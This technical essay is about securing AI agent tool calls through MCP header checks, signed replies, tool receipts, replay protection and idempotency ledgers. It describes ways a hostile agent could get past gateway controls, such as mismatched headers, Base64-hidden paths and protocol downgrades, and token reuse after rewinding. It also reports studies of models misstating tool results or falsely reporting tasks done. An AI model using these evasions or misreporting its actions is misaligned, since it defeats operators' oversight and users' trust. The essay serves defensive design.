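The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires a client to copy certain fields from the JSON body into HTTP headers, so that a gateway or load balancer can handle the request without parsing the body. `Mcp-Method` contains the type of request and `Mcp-Name` the name of the tool. A server can also require headers for particular tool arguments. If it marks a file tool's path this way, the client must add a header such as `Mcp-Param-Path: config/tax.toml`, which a gateway can use to apply a rule about directories. This duplication creates a new way for programs to interpret the same request differently, because one may read the headers and another the body, and the two might not match.

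A hostile agent could try to give the gateway and the server different information:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Name: read_file
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "overwrite_file", "arguments": {...}}}
```

The gateway reads the header and allows what appears to be a harmless read, but a server that looked only at the body would overwrite the file. The specification therefore requires any server that processes the body to compare the two and reject the request with HTTP status 400 and a `HeaderMismatch` error if they differ or a required header is missing. A signature would not replace this check, because a hostile agent could sign the contradictory request. The check also helps when the agent is honest, because the August WIMSE draft didn't include MCP's headers among those senders were to sign.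 A proxy could therefore change `Mcp-Name` without breaking a WIMSE signature, and only the comparison would reveal it.

Both ends have to interpret the values the same way for the comparison to work. The specification has servers compare integers as numbers, so `42.0` in one place matches `42` in the other. It limits copied integers to the range JavaScript represents exactly and doesn't allow fractional numbers. Text that isn't safe in a header has to be encoded in Base64 and placed between two markers, and the server decodes it before comparing.

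A gateway has to decode it too. A hostile agent can write the path `deploy/keys.toml` like this:

```
Mcp-Param-Path: =?base64?ZGVwbG95L2tleXMudG9tbA==?=
```

A gateway that searches the undecoded header for `deploy/` finds nothing, while the server decodes the value and finds that it matches the body. The specification requires gateways that inspect these values to decode them.

The gateway also relies on the server to check later that a request's headers match its body. A server that supports only older versions of MCP doesn't make this check, so an agent could request an old version and put whatever it likes in the headers. The specification recommends, but doesn't require, that gateways enforcing a policy refuse requests with an older version or none. An operator should send each server behind the gateway one deliberately mismatched request to confirm that the server rejects it.

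### Tying a reply to its request

A signature on a reply shows that the runtime produced it, but not which request it answers. If the agent tries to overwrite two files and only the first write succeeds, a relay could deliver the signed success message for the first write as the reply to both.

Backman and colleagues let the server include parts of the request in the signature on its reply. The parameter `req` marks these parts. For the tax file, the base for the reply could be:

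```
"@status": 200
"content-digest": sha-256=:<hash of the reply's body>:
"@method";req: POST
"@authority";req: runtime.example:7000
"@path";req: /actions
"@query";req: ?dry_run=true
"content-digest";req: sha-256=:<hash of the request's body>:
"@signature-params": ("@status" "content-digest" "@method";req "@authority";req "@path";req "@query";req "content-digest";req);created=1791331201;keyid="runtime-1"
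```

The reply doesn't repeat the values from the request, so the agent has to keep its request until it has checked the signature. A success message for another file would fail this check because that request's body has a different hash. The agent would also discover that a proxy had removed `dry_run=true`, since the runtime would have signed an empty query, but only after the file had changed. If a proxy has a valid reason to rewrite the host name, the server must leave the host name out of the signature, or the agent will reject a legitimate reply.

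These fields don't distinguish two identical requests. An agent that reads `config/tax.toml` on Monday and again on Friday sends the same method, address and body both times, so a relay can answer Friday's request with Monday's signed reply unless the agent checks the reply's age. Salowey and Sheffer solve this by requiring every signed reply to include the nonce from its request, in a signed parameter called `wimse-req-nonce`. The agent compares this nonce with the one it sent.

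A client that wants a signed reply has to demand one in its request. The server must then sign its reply or return an error, and the client must refuse an unsigned reply. Without that demand, a proxy can strip the signature and the client has to accept the unsigned reply. Signing may be impractical for very long or streamed replies, and MCP servers may answer any request with a stream. The server should therefore check whether it can sign before it writes the file. If it finds out afterward that it can't, it must return an error even though the write succeeded, and the agent may try again.

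On the Unix socket hop, the executor can achieve the same with a MAC:

```
tag = MAC(reply key, enc("reply") enc(request nonce) enc(SHA-256 of request) enc(result))
```

OpenClaw's client accepts untagged replies. To detect a false app, it would need something of this kind and a key that the false app can't read.

### Signed receipts for tool calls

The user can still receive a distorted version of an authentic reply, because the model paraphrases it. The model's answer may describe a write that never happened, or five search results when the tool returned three. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that compares the model's answer with records of what its tools did.

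After each tool call, the NabaOS runtime creates a receipt with the tool's name, hashes of its input and output, the number of results, some facts extracted from the output, and the time. It adds an HMAC-SHA256 tag under a key that the model never sees. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's identifier. In its answer, the model must label each claim as, for example, a direct observation or an inference, and cite the receipt that supports it. The runtime then looks up the receipts and checks the claims against them.

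Basu tested this on 1,800 artificial scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. In two thirds of them, Basu planted an error in an otherwise correct answer, with 200 scenarios for each type of error.

| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found", although the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact from the tool's output | 89.1% |
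| A wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as the tool's output | 82.3% |
| A source that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

The system also raised false alarms on 4 per cent of the correct answers, and the checks took about 12 milliseconds per response. Asking the model twice and comparing the answers found 45 per cent of the errors, with 12 per cent false alarms. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91 per cent for NabaOS, but the six types were equally common and their detection rates average only 87 per cent. The system also missed almost 6 per cent of the invented tool calls, which is odd because Basu describes that check as a deterministic search for a receipt, and an invented call has no receipt.

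These figures measure how well the comparison works, but they provide little evidence about the tags because none of the planted errors was a forged or altered receipt. The runtime creates, stores and checks the receipts itself, so an ordinary protected log would probably have caught the same errors. The tags become useful if someone else can modify the stored receipts, or if the receipts go to another program that shares the key.

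Basu's published formula computes the tag over the identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time, but not over the number of results or the extracted facts. Basu states that changing the number would invalidate the tag, but with the formula as printed, someone with access to the stored receipts could change three results to five and the tag would still verify. A checker could detect the change by going back to the tool's output, whose hash the tag covers, but the comparison Basu describes uses the unprotected fields.

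The labels also depend on the model's cooperation. Across models, between 85 and 92 per cent of responses included them, and NabaOS treats responses without labels as unsupported. A hostile model could label its inferences as observations, but it couldn't produce a valid receipt for a call that never happened. If a tool returns false data, the runtime still issues a valid receipt for it.

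## Repeated messages and repeated actions

A signature stays valid when someone resends the request, so the receiver can refuse the repeat only if it keeps some record of earlier requests or asks the sender for a new value.

Repeating a payment can do harm, whereas overwriting a file twice with the same text often does not. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a supplier $500 and confirms the payment once. The supplier could still receive $1,000 in three ways.

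| Failure | What happens | What the receiver needs to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Message replay | Someone resends the exact bytes of the signed request | A record of accepted messages, or a fresh challenge |
| Token reuse | The agent writes a new request, with a new nonce, and attaches an approval token it has already used | A record of used tokens |
| Semantic replay | The agent writes a new request and gets a new token for it from the same confirmation | A record of what the user confirmed and how often it has happened |

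A nonce store won't detect a used token sent in a new message, because the message has a new nonce. A record of used tokens will detect that, but not a new token issued for an old confirmation. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this second failure semantic replay and defines it as using an authorisation more often than its budget allows, even if each token works only once.

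### Four ways to recognise an old message

With timestamps alone, the executor can refuse requests older than, say, 30 seconds without storing anything, but an attacker can replay a request any number of times within those 30 seconds. The executor can prevent these replays by also keeping a nonce store, or by using counters or challenges instead of timestamps.

| Method | State the receiver keeps | Clocks | Simultaneous requests | After the receiver restarts |
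|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp only | None | Must roughly agree | It accepts every copy that arrives in time | Nothing changes |
| Timestamp and nonce store | One entry for each recent request | Must roughly agree | It must check and store a nonce in one indivisible step | An empty store lets recent requests through again |
| Counter | The highest number from each sender | Not needed | A request overtaken by a later one looks old, unless the receiver also tracks which recent numbers are missing | If it has lost the number, it accepts old requests |
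| Challenge-response | Each unanswered challenge | Only its own, to expire challenges | Each request needs its own challenge | Senders have to ask for new challenges |

A counter works well on a single connection between the runtime and the executor, where requests arrive in order. A nonce store is easier when an agent sends requests over several connections at once. Challenge-response requires an extra exchange but fails more safely than the others, because a receiver that has lost its record of the challenges it issued refuses requests instead of accepting old ones.

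Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, use challenge-response in a protocol that lets an agent cause the use of a password or key without ever holding it. A trusted program, the custodian, keeps the secret. For each operation the agent proposes, the custodian generates a random value *r*, and the user's device signs this hash:

```
H(label, r, H(operation))
```

The custodian deletes the challenge *r* when the signed answer arrives, even if the answer then fails another check. An attacker therefore can't test several answers against one challenge, but the user has to sign again if an answer is damaged. Unanswered challenges expire within minutes.

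When the sender chooses the nonce, the receiver should verify the tag before storing the nonce. Otherwise, an attacker without a key could fill the store with invented nonces. An attacker who saw a genuine request in transit could also send its nonce first, causing the receiver to reject the genuine request as a repeat.

Checking whether a nonce has been used and storing it must be a single atomic step. Otherwise, two threads could look up the same nonce at the same moment, both find nothing, and both carry out the payment. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, prevent this with a database operation that stores a value only if it isn't there yet. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) shows that a server must likewise atomically claim a payment credential before it provides a service, or one payment can buy the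 service several times.

### How many nonces to store, and for how long

The broker in Commey's system, which does the work of both runtime and executor, accepts timestamps up to 30 seconds behind its own clock and 1 second ahead. In Commey's tests, it handled at most about 300 requests a second. A request dated 1 second ahead remains acceptable for 31 seconds after it arrives, so the store has to hold:

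```
nonces = request rate x (seconds back + seconds ahead)
       = 300 x (30 + 1)
       = 9,300
```

Saving memory is a poor reason to delete nonces early. Commey's nonces are 16 bytes long, so 9,300 of them take up about 150 kilobytes, plus database overhead. At 10,000 requests a second, the same window would hold 310,000 nonces, or about 5 megabytes.

A designer might still delete them too soon by mistake, for example by keeping each nonce for 30 seconds after it arrives:

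```
12:00:00.0  A request dated 12:00:01.0 arrives. The executor accepts it and stores the nonce.
12:00:30.0  The executor deletes the nonce.
12:00:30.5  A copy arrives. By its timestamp it is 29.5 seconds old, so the executor accepts it.
12:00:31.0  The timestamp expires.
```

The executor should instead keep each nonce until the request's timestamp expires.

Lan and colleagues' published algorithm has a larger gap of this kind. Their verifier checks payment mandates, which are signed permissions for an agent to make a particular payment. It rejects a mandate whose timestamp is older than a set window, but it doesn't limit how far ahead the timestamp may be, and it stores the nonce for only one window after first use. With a 60-second window, a mandate dated ten minutes ahead would be accepted about once a minute for eleven minutes. The agent can't choose the date, because the user's side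 signs the mandate, but a fast clock on the user's side could produce such a mandate. In simulation, the verifier averaged 3.8 milliseconds per check under a load of 10,000 transactions a second and stopped every attack that Lan and colleagues tried, but none of the attacks they describe involves a future timestamp.

A hostile agent with a valid key could also fill the nonce store by sending requests rapidly. If the executor deletes the oldest nonces to make room, the requests they belonged to can be replayed. The executor should instead refuse new requests when the store is full, and limit how much of the store each agent can use.

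If the executor keeps nonces only in memory, a restart erases them, which has the same effect as deleting them early. After a restart five seconds after a payment, the executor has no record of the payment's nonce, and the request is still recent enough to pass. Removing the freshness checks from Commey's system let both replay attacks in the test suite succeed, one of them across a restart.

Commey's broker refuses requests signed before it started. It also writes each nonce to disk before accepting the request, which slows it somewhat. The start-up rule isn't enough by itself because the broker accepts requests dated up to a second ahead, to allow for fast clocks. If it accepts a request dated 0.9 seconds ahead and restarts within half a second, the request appears to have been signed after the restart, and only the record on disk shows that a second copy is a repeat. An executor without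 such a record could refuse every request dated earlier than one second after its start. Honest senders would then have to wait about a second, and the rule would fail if someone set the clock back during the restart.

### What the connection already prevents

Within one connection, TLS prevents tampering, replay and reordering, so an attacker on the network can't copy part of the agent's connection and insert it again later. A Unix stream socket gives the same protection, so the executor doesn't need nonces against outsiders in either case. IETF's *The Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Protocol Version 1.3* describes a version of TLS for networks that may lose or reorder data, with equivalent guarantees except for protection against replay and reordering.

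Neither protection extends to a second connection. Someone who finds a signed request in a proxy's log can open a new TLS connection to the runtime and send it, and TLS will treat it as new data. An honest runtime can also cause a repeat on the Unix socket. If the connection breaks after the executor reads a request but before it replies, the runtime may reconnect and send the request again, and the kernel will correctly deliver both copies.

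TLS protects against repeated messages within one connection, but early data is an exception. A client that has connected before can send early data with its opening message to save a round trip. The server hasn't yet contributed anything new to the exchange, so an attacker who records this data may be able to send it again. If the data contains a payment request, the attacker can't read or change it but might cause a second payment. The announcement of the IETF's RFC 8470, *Using Early Data in HTTP* (2018), warns of this risk.

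RFC 8470 lets the server wait until the handshake is complete before it processes a request sent as early data. The server can also answer with status 425 (Too Early), so that the client retries without early data. Only the server that carries out the request can determine whether repeating it would be harmful, so a proxy in front of the runtime can't make that decision. The simplest policy for a runtime is probably to refuse early data for any request that changes a file or an account.

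The IETF lists three defences against replay of TLS early data: single-use tickets, a record of opening messages, and freshness checks. These have the same problems as the executor's store. According to *TLS 1.3 0-RTT and Anti-Replay*, a commentary on the standard, a service that keeps a separate record in each zone can accept one replay per zone. A server that has just started should also refuse early data until its recording window no longer includes the time it started.

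### Used tokens that reappear

Using a single-use token doesn't change its signature, so the server must keep a record of used tokens. The agent's memory can't replace that record, because users and frameworks can rewind an agent to an earlier point.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to delete one customer's data. A manager approves, and the agent receives a single-use token and uses it to delete the data. The employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval. The agent has the token again and doesn't remember using it, so the employee tells it to delete another customer's data.

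Both attempts to reuse a token succeeded when the simulated server checked only the signature, while a server that also recorded used tokens rejected all reuse attempts. Two trials are very few, but the result follows from what each server stored. Naming the customer in the token would have prevented the deletion of the other customer's data, but not a second use of the token on the same customer.

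The server's own record can also revert to an earlier state. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about HashiCorp Vault, a program for storing secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored a database snapshot. Restoring an old backup of a nonce store would cause the same problem, at least for requests whose timestamps were still valid.

### Why agents repeat actions

When a request times out, the sender can't tell whether the action failed, succeeded or is still in progress. Programmers usually make the call safe to repeat by giving it a reference number, which the service uses to recognise a retry. This works for ordinary programs because they send the same request again, but an agent may write a new request that the service doesn't recognise as a retry.

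In Zheng and colleagues' main experiment, an agent transferred money with a random reference number, crashed, and resumed from a point before the transfer. It generated a new reference number each time, and the simulated bank paid twice in all 10 trials. Another 10 trials without a restore produced no duplicate payments. An attacker who controls another service that the agent uses could cause the crash deliberately. Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that ensured a tool call would run exactly once.

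More capable models handle some of these cases well. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran 25,930 episodes with nine models in a sandbox of simulated services and counted the actions that actually took effect. The instructions told the models to perform every action exactly once. The results for the six strongest models depended on the fault:

| Fault | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|
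| The action succeeded, but the reply never arrived | 0.5% |
| The action took effect 90 seconds after the request | 56% |
| The network delivered a successful request twice | 74% |

When a reply was lost, the models usually checked whether the action had happened before retrying. If the original request was still in progress, the check found nothing and the retry produced a duplicate. When the network delivered a request twice, the model received an ordinary success message, and nothing in it indicated a duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90 per cent of the episodes with a duplicate, so its report is poor evidence that an action happened only once.

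Li proves that checking before a retry can't always work. If the original request never executes, an agent that always completes the task must eventually send it again, say after ten minutes. If the original instead executes after eleven minutes, the agent sees the same thing up to the retry, so it still sends the request again and the action happens twice. Waiting helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. When the delay was always 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds before checking gave exactly one execution in 99 per cent of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour raised that share only to 84 per cent.

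### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. A service can make a payment idempotent by accepting an idempotency key, a value that identifies one intended action. The service stores the key with the result. If the key arrives again, the service returns the stored result instead of paying again.

A nonce identifies a message and an idempotency key identifies an action, so a proper retry has a new nonce and the old key:

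```
attempt 1:  nonce = a91f...   key = pay-7731
attempt 2:  nonce = 04cc...   key = pay-7731
```

If a sender retries a payment request with a new nonce and the same idempotency key, the receiver's replay check accepts both messages and the bank pays once. The receiver would reject the retry if the sender reused the nonce, and the bank would treat it as another payment if the sender changed the key.

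When Li changed the simulated services so that every action accepted a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 per cent. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key while the first request was still in progress produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent no key with the first attempt or changed it for the second. Adding a key only on the retry doesn't help, because the service can't match it to a first request that had none.

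*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) treats a retry as justified if a valid key guarantees that the retry can't cause a second effect, or if the evidence shows that the original attempt has ended without an effect and can't take effect later. A lookup that finds nothing usually doesn't establish either condition.

Models don't always choose the right key for a retry. Liu and colleagues gave three OpenAI models the correct key and, in some prompts, an irrelevant one. GPT-5.6 Luna used the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labelled the irrelevant key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". In the other 30 decisions, it retried with the wrong key 11 times and left the matter unresolved 19 times. The other two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, were right every time. The test covered four software tasks and used phrasings that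 Liu and colleagues had chosen, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes occur in practice. But an attacker who can get text into the model's input could try a similar label, which is a good reason to have the runtime attach the key.

The runtime then needs a rule for generating keys. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes this one:

```
key = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)
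```

The last field of the key is the current time, rounded to some interval. If the interval is an hour, a payment at 11:59 and its retry at 12:01 have different keys, so the bank may pay twice. If the user wants two separate $500 payments to the same payee, at 11:10 and 11:40, both have the same key, so the bank pays only once. The amount, payee and time don't determine whether the user meant one payment or two, so the runtime has to get this from the user's confirmation.

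### How CapLease records an authorisation

Xu and colleagues' system, CapLease, keeps a durable record of each authorisation in a database that they call a ledger. An authorisation consists of three things:

```
authorisation = (action, confirmation, budget)
action        = (user, operation, arguments, target resource)
```

The confirmation is a particular event in which an authenticated user agreed to the action shown. The budget is the number of times the action may happen, which is 1 for the payment. The ledger allows only one record for each combination of action and confirmation, so repeating the request returns the existing record. The combination doesn't include the agent's session or the program that carries out the action, so restarting the agent or passing the task to another worker doesn't create a new budget. If the user wants to pay another $500, a second confirmation creates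 a second authorisation.

Each permitted execution has a slot in the ledger, which passes through three states:

```
Issued  ->  Prepared  ->  Committed
```

*Issued* means the execution is available. Before contacting the bank, the executor changes the slot to *Prepared* in an atomic step that only one worker can complete. *Committed* means the ledger has a receipt from the bank. The user can revoke an Issued slot, but not a Prepared one, because the bank may already have received the request.

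Preparation also creates an idempotency key from the record's identifier, the number of the slot and the name of the tool:

```
key = H(record identifier, slot number, tool)
```

None of these values changes when the agent rewords its request or starts again, so the key stays the same too.

Xu and colleagues use the example of a $500 transfer whose acknowledgement never arrives. Under CapLease, it works as follows:

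1. The user confirms the transfer once. The ledger creates a record with one Issued slot.
2. The executor changes the slot to Prepared and obtains the key.
3. It sends the transfer to the bank with the key. The bank moves $500 and stores the key, but its reply gets lost.
4. The agent sees no result and asks for the transfer again, perhaps in different words.
5. The ledger finds the existing record for this action and confirmation. It doesn't create another slot.
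6. The executor finds the slot in the Prepared state and repeats the call with the same key.
7. The bank recognises the key and returns the first receipt without moving any money. The ledger checks that the receipt contains the key and marks the slot Committed.

At step 5, an issuer that tracked only its tokens would have had a record that the first token was used, but it would still have issued a new one and mistakenly let the executor send another $500.

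The executor may also crash at any point in this sequence.

| When the executor crashes | State in the ledger | What happens on recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Before preparation | Issued | The transfer starts normally |
| After preparation, before the call | Prepared | The executor calls the bank with the key, and the bank pays for the first time |
| After the payment, before the receipt arrives | Prepared | The executor calls the bank with the key, and the bank returns the earlier receipt |
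| After the ledger has stored the receipt | Committed | Nothing |

The ledger looks the same whether the crash happened just before the call or just after the payment. The key makes the same response correct in both cases.

CapLease depends on correctly deciding whether two requests mean the same action. An amount of `500` should match one of `500.00`, but two different account numbers should not match. Each tool needs its own rules for this, and sorting JSON fields isn't enough. Xu and colleagues tested their rules on 324 pairs of equivalent calls and 324 pairs with different effects. The rules reduced the share of equivalent pairs left unmatched from 13.9 to 0.9 per cent, and matched none of the pairs with different effects.

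The system that collects confirmations must also register each button press only once. If the user presses the button once but a network retry registers two confirmations, the ledger will work as designed and allow two transfers. Xu and colleagues assume that this can't happen, and that nobody can restore the ledger to an earlier state.

### Measurements and the comparison with SUDP

Xu and colleagues measured how often agents repeat a request by running models from three families on 282 high-risk actions, such as payments and password changes. Each action had one of four uncertain outcomes, and they ran each combination three times, giving 10,152 trajectories. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 4,036 of them (39.8 per cent).

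| Uncertain outcome | Equivalent action proposed again |
|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58.0% |
| Timeout | 46.0% |
| Ambiguous result | 31.0% |
| Delegation or restart | 24.0% |

The 58.0 per cent refers to repeated proposals, not duplicate payments, so it doesn't contradict Li's 0.5 per cent for lost replies. An agent can be right to propose an action again if the first attempt failed. The figures show how often a runtime may have to decide whether a request is new.

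An issuer that tracked only individual tokens would have issued a new token for each of the 4,036 proposals. Xu and colleagues report the same result for SUDP, which refused to redeem a grant twice but allowed a new grant for the same confirmation. CapLease prevented all these repeats.

The comparison seems somewhat unfair to SUDP. In Yu and colleagues' protocol, every grant needs a new signature from the user's authenticator over a new challenge. If an agent proposed the transfer again, the user's device would show a second prompt, and no money would move unless the user approved it. Xu and colleagues' result fits a deployment in which software issues further grants after a single confirmation. SUDP permits something close to this, because the authoriser may be an agent. Even with a human authoriser, CapLease has an advantage after a lost acknowledgement. A user who sees a second prompt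 may reasonably think that the first transfer failed and approve another one, whereas CapLease finishes the original transfer without prompting the user again.

Xu and colleagues also built a plain server ledger with the same records and states as CapLease. CapLease gives the executor an authenticated document listing the terms of the authorisation, whereas the plain ledger gives it only a reference and checks each step on the server. Both prevented every repeat in the tests, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the protection comes from the durable state, not the form of the token. A designer whose executor can already reach a reliable database can therefore do without the document, though it may still be useful where separate components need to inspect what the user authorised.

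In tests of the ledger with budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10, none of 7,896 cases exceeded its budget. Xu and colleagues also killed and restarted processes at twelve points in 12,000 runs, which caused no duplicate effects as long as the receiving service honoured the key. Issuing, preparing and committing an authorisation took 0.92 milliseconds on average, and 95 per cent of cases took at most 1.41 milliseconds. This is a small delay for a payment, although a ledger on another machine would add network time.

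The agent also needs to know why the runtime refused a request. On 100 tasks that included an attack, agents safely completed 9 after a plain refusal, 37 when the refusal had a structured explanation, and 55 when they used the reason to make a new plan.

### Services that do not honour the key

CapLease can limit how often the executor starts an action, but only the receiving service can make repeated calls harmless. When Xu and colleagues used a service that ignored the key, a crash after the effect but before the receipt caused duplicates. The ledger had worked correctly, but the service processed the recovery call as a new order.

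Even a service that honours keys keeps them for a limited time, which is 24 hours in RetryBench's test contract. If the executor recovers a Prepared transfer two days later, such a service will no longer have the key and may pay again. The ledger should therefore store the service's retention period and stop automatic retries before that period ends. Someone then has to find out what happened to the transfer.

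The same applies from the start if a service accepts no keys. The executor can look up the result if the service reports it reliably, or wait if the maximum delay is known. Otherwise, it should leave the slot Prepared and ask a person. This may delay a payment, but a late payment is usually easier to correct than a double payment.

For the tax file, the executor is itself the receiving service, and it can make the write conditional on the file's current version:

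```
{"action": "overwrite", "path": "config/tax.toml", "if_version": 14, "content": "vat = 21"}
```

The executor increases the version number with every write, so a repeat of this request fails even if someone has since corrected the rate to 22. A hash of the old text would be weaker, because it would match again if someone restored that text. The executor has to check the version and replace the file with no other write in between. It also has to be the only program that writes the file, since an editor that changed the text directly would leave the version at 14.

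## Carrying proof through the runtime to the executor

Suppose the runtime correctly verifies the agent's certificate on the HTTP hop, checks the body's hash and stores the nonce. It then writes the request to the Unix socket, and the executor gets the runtime's user number from the kernel. Both hops are authenticated, but TLS protected the request only as far as the runtime, and the executor has no evidence that any agent asked for `vat = 21`. If an attacker controlled the runtime, the executor would receive the same user number and an equally well-formed request.

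The executor can detect a request invented by the runtime only if genuine requests carry proof that the runtime couldn't have made. The same is true when a bridge from a TCP port to the socket relays the requests.

### What the executor may conclude

Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, provide a logic for working out who is responsible for a request. A principal is any source of statements, such as a person, a machine, a key or a connection. "*A* says *s*" means that a program may proceed as though *A* had made the statement *s*. Only a channel, such as a socket or a signing key, can make statements to a computer directly. The computer has to deduce everything else from the relation "speaks for", written ⇒:

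```
if  A ⇒ B  and  A says s,  then  B says s
```

If the launcher enrolled key K7 for agent-7's sandbox, then K7 ⇒ agent-7. A program that verifies a signature under K7 on the overwrite request can therefore conclude that agent-7 says "overwrite".

On the executor's socket, the kernel's report establishes only that the socket speaks for the runtime. A message there that names agent-7 is a quotation:

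```
runtime says (agent-7 says overwrite)
```

The runtime could be mistaken or lying when it quotes agent-7, so the quote doesn't prove that agent-7 says "overwrite". To treat the request as the agent's own, the executor needs the further premise that the runtime speaks for agent-7 whenever it quotes agent-7. In the logic, a principal can let another speak for it by saying so, and anyone who already speaks for that principal can do this on its behalf. Programmers often add the premise without noticing, by writing code that reads the agent's name from the message and applies that agent's permissions.

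The premise that the runtime speaks for agent-7 can be narrowed. Lampson and colleagues mention a form of "speaks for" that covers only statements about one file. An operator could likewise let the runtime speak for agent-7 only about files under `config/`. If the executor enforces that limit itself, a compromised runtime couldn't use agent-7's name to change `deploy/keys.toml`.

Each premise also has a lifetime, and the conclusion holds only until the first premise expires. If agent-7's enrolment ends at noon, the executor should refuse its requests after noon even if a token is marked valid until 12:05. Apart from these lifetimes, the logic doesn't account for timeliness, so it can't distinguish a new request from a replayed one.

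In *Authentication in the Taos Operating System*, Wobber, Abadi and colleagues (1994) moved the management of principals and credentials into an operating system component that applications used through a narrow interface.

### Three ways to pass on the request

The simplest design is for the runtime to vouch for the agent:

```
{"agent": "agent-7",
 "request": {"action": "overwrite", "path": "config/tax.toml", "content": "vat = 21"}}
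```

The executor needs no keys and very little code. But a compromised runtime can forge any request from any agent, even one that isn't running. Adding a MAC doesn't help, because the runtime holds the key.

Alternatively, the runtime can forward the agent's signature with the request, and the executor can check it again. This requires a public-key signature. Lampson and colleagues observe that someone who receives a forwarded public-key message can be as sure of its source as the program that forwarded it, whereas a shared-key message needs a trusted relay to translate it. The executor can now deduce that agent-7 says "overwrite" without trusting the runtime, provided that four conditions hold:

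- The executor gets the agent's public key from the launcher. If the runtime supplied it, a compromised runtime could substitute its own.
- The signature covers the name of the executor. Otherwise, a runtime with two executors could send one request to both, much as OpenClaw's approvals worked on the wrong node.
- The executor keeps its own record of nonces, because a compromised runtime can ignore its own.
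- The runtime forwards exactly what the agent signed. An HTTP message signature also covers parts such as the method and path, so it is simpler for the agent to sign the action object separately.

Under the last condition, the runtime can't write a new message for the executor, so both must parse the agent's text the same way.

The agent's signature also doesn't show that the runtime approved the request. If the executor acted on that signature alone, an agent that could reach the socket would bypass the runtime's policy. The executor should therefore require statements from both the agent and the runtime, which the logic represents as the joint principal agent-7 ∧ runtime.

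In a third design, the runtime checks the request and issues a short-lived execution token for it:

```
token = Sign(runtime key, enc("execute") enc(SHA-256 of request) enc("executor-1")
                          enc("agent-7") enc(expiry) enc(token id))
```

The executor hashes the request it received and compares the result with the hash in the token. It also checks that the token names it as the recipient and hasn't expired, then records the token's identifier as used. The token is still only the runtime's report of what the agent requested, so a compromised runtime can forge as much as it could by vouching for the agent. The token does protect against other programs that carry it to the executor, such as a queue, a bridge or a helper process, because they can't use it for a different request, with another executor or after it expires.

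| What a compromised runtime can do | Vouching | Agent's signature and runtime's approval | Execution token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent a request from an honest agent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Change the path or content | Yes | No | Yes |
| Approve a genuine request that policy forbids | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Have one request carried out twice | Yes | Only if the executor keeps no nonces | Yes, with a second token |
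| Withhold a request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invent the reply to the agent | Yes | Yes, unless the executor signs it | Yes, unless the executor signs it |

Forwarding signatures limits what a hostile agent can do if it takes over the runtime, even though the agent will sign whatever the attacker wants. Suppose agent-7 takes over the runtime through a bug in its HTTP parser. If the executor relies on vouching or execution tokens, agent-7 gains the permissions of every agent that uses the runtime. With forwarded signatures, it escapes the runtime's policy but still can't act as agent-8. This seems worth the extra code for a runtime that serves many agents with different permissions. For one agent and a small runtime connected to the executor by a private socket pair, vouching is probably enough.

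### Separating the verifier from the rest of the runtime

An execution token is more useful if the part of the runtime that faces the agent can't issue it. *PACE* specifies a protocol in which a separate verifier approves each tool call and creates this token:

```
token = MAC(k', attempt id, sequence number, state version, policy version,
                hash of the proposed call, hash of the required interventions)
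```

Only the verifier and the executor have the key k', so an attacker who takes over a component that prepares the evidence about a call still has to get a call past the verifier. The hash of the proposed call covers its exact bytes, the versions of the resources it uses and its idempotency key. The interventions are changes the executor must make, such as rewriting an argument or blocking the call.

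The executor rechecks the two version numbers and marks the token as used in one atomic step. If either the task's recorded history or the policy has changed, it refuses the call. The token doesn't expire after a set time, but this check is stricter than an expiry time, because a token with a 30-second lifetime would remain valid if an operator changed the policy after two seconds. The token also doesn't name the executor, which is safe as long as only one executor has the key. A deployment with several executors would probably need a separate key for each.

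The protocol doesn't protect against a compromised mediation layer. Someone with the separate key to the system's log could invent the history on which the verifier bases its decisions. Two fast paths also release calls without any token, so an executor that supports them would need another way to recognise these calls.

The experiments in *PACE* used the single-process prototype, so they didn't test this protocol or whether the token would work between separate programs. In one experiment, an adaptive attack succeeded on 21 of 30 targets without the defence and on none with it, which is evidence that the policy checks work.

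### Tying a credential to one connection

A genuine credential can also reach the wrong connection. This matters particularly for remote attestation, in which a machine's hardware or firmware signs a statement, called evidence, about the software the machine is running. In slides from March, Sardar (2026) describes a relay attack on a client that wants to verify an AI agent this way:

1. The client connects to the attacker, believing that it has reached the agent, and sends a nonce.
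2. The attacker passes the nonce to a genuine agent.
3. The genuine agent returns evidence that includes the nonce.
4. The attacker passes the evidence to the client, which accepts it and sends its secrets to the attacker.

The evidence is authentic and fresh, but it describes a machine at the end of a different connection. Lampson and colleagues identified the underlying problem in 1992. A statement that "the channel carrying this message" speaks for someone proves nothing, because an attacker can copy the message to another channel, so the statement has to name the specific channel.

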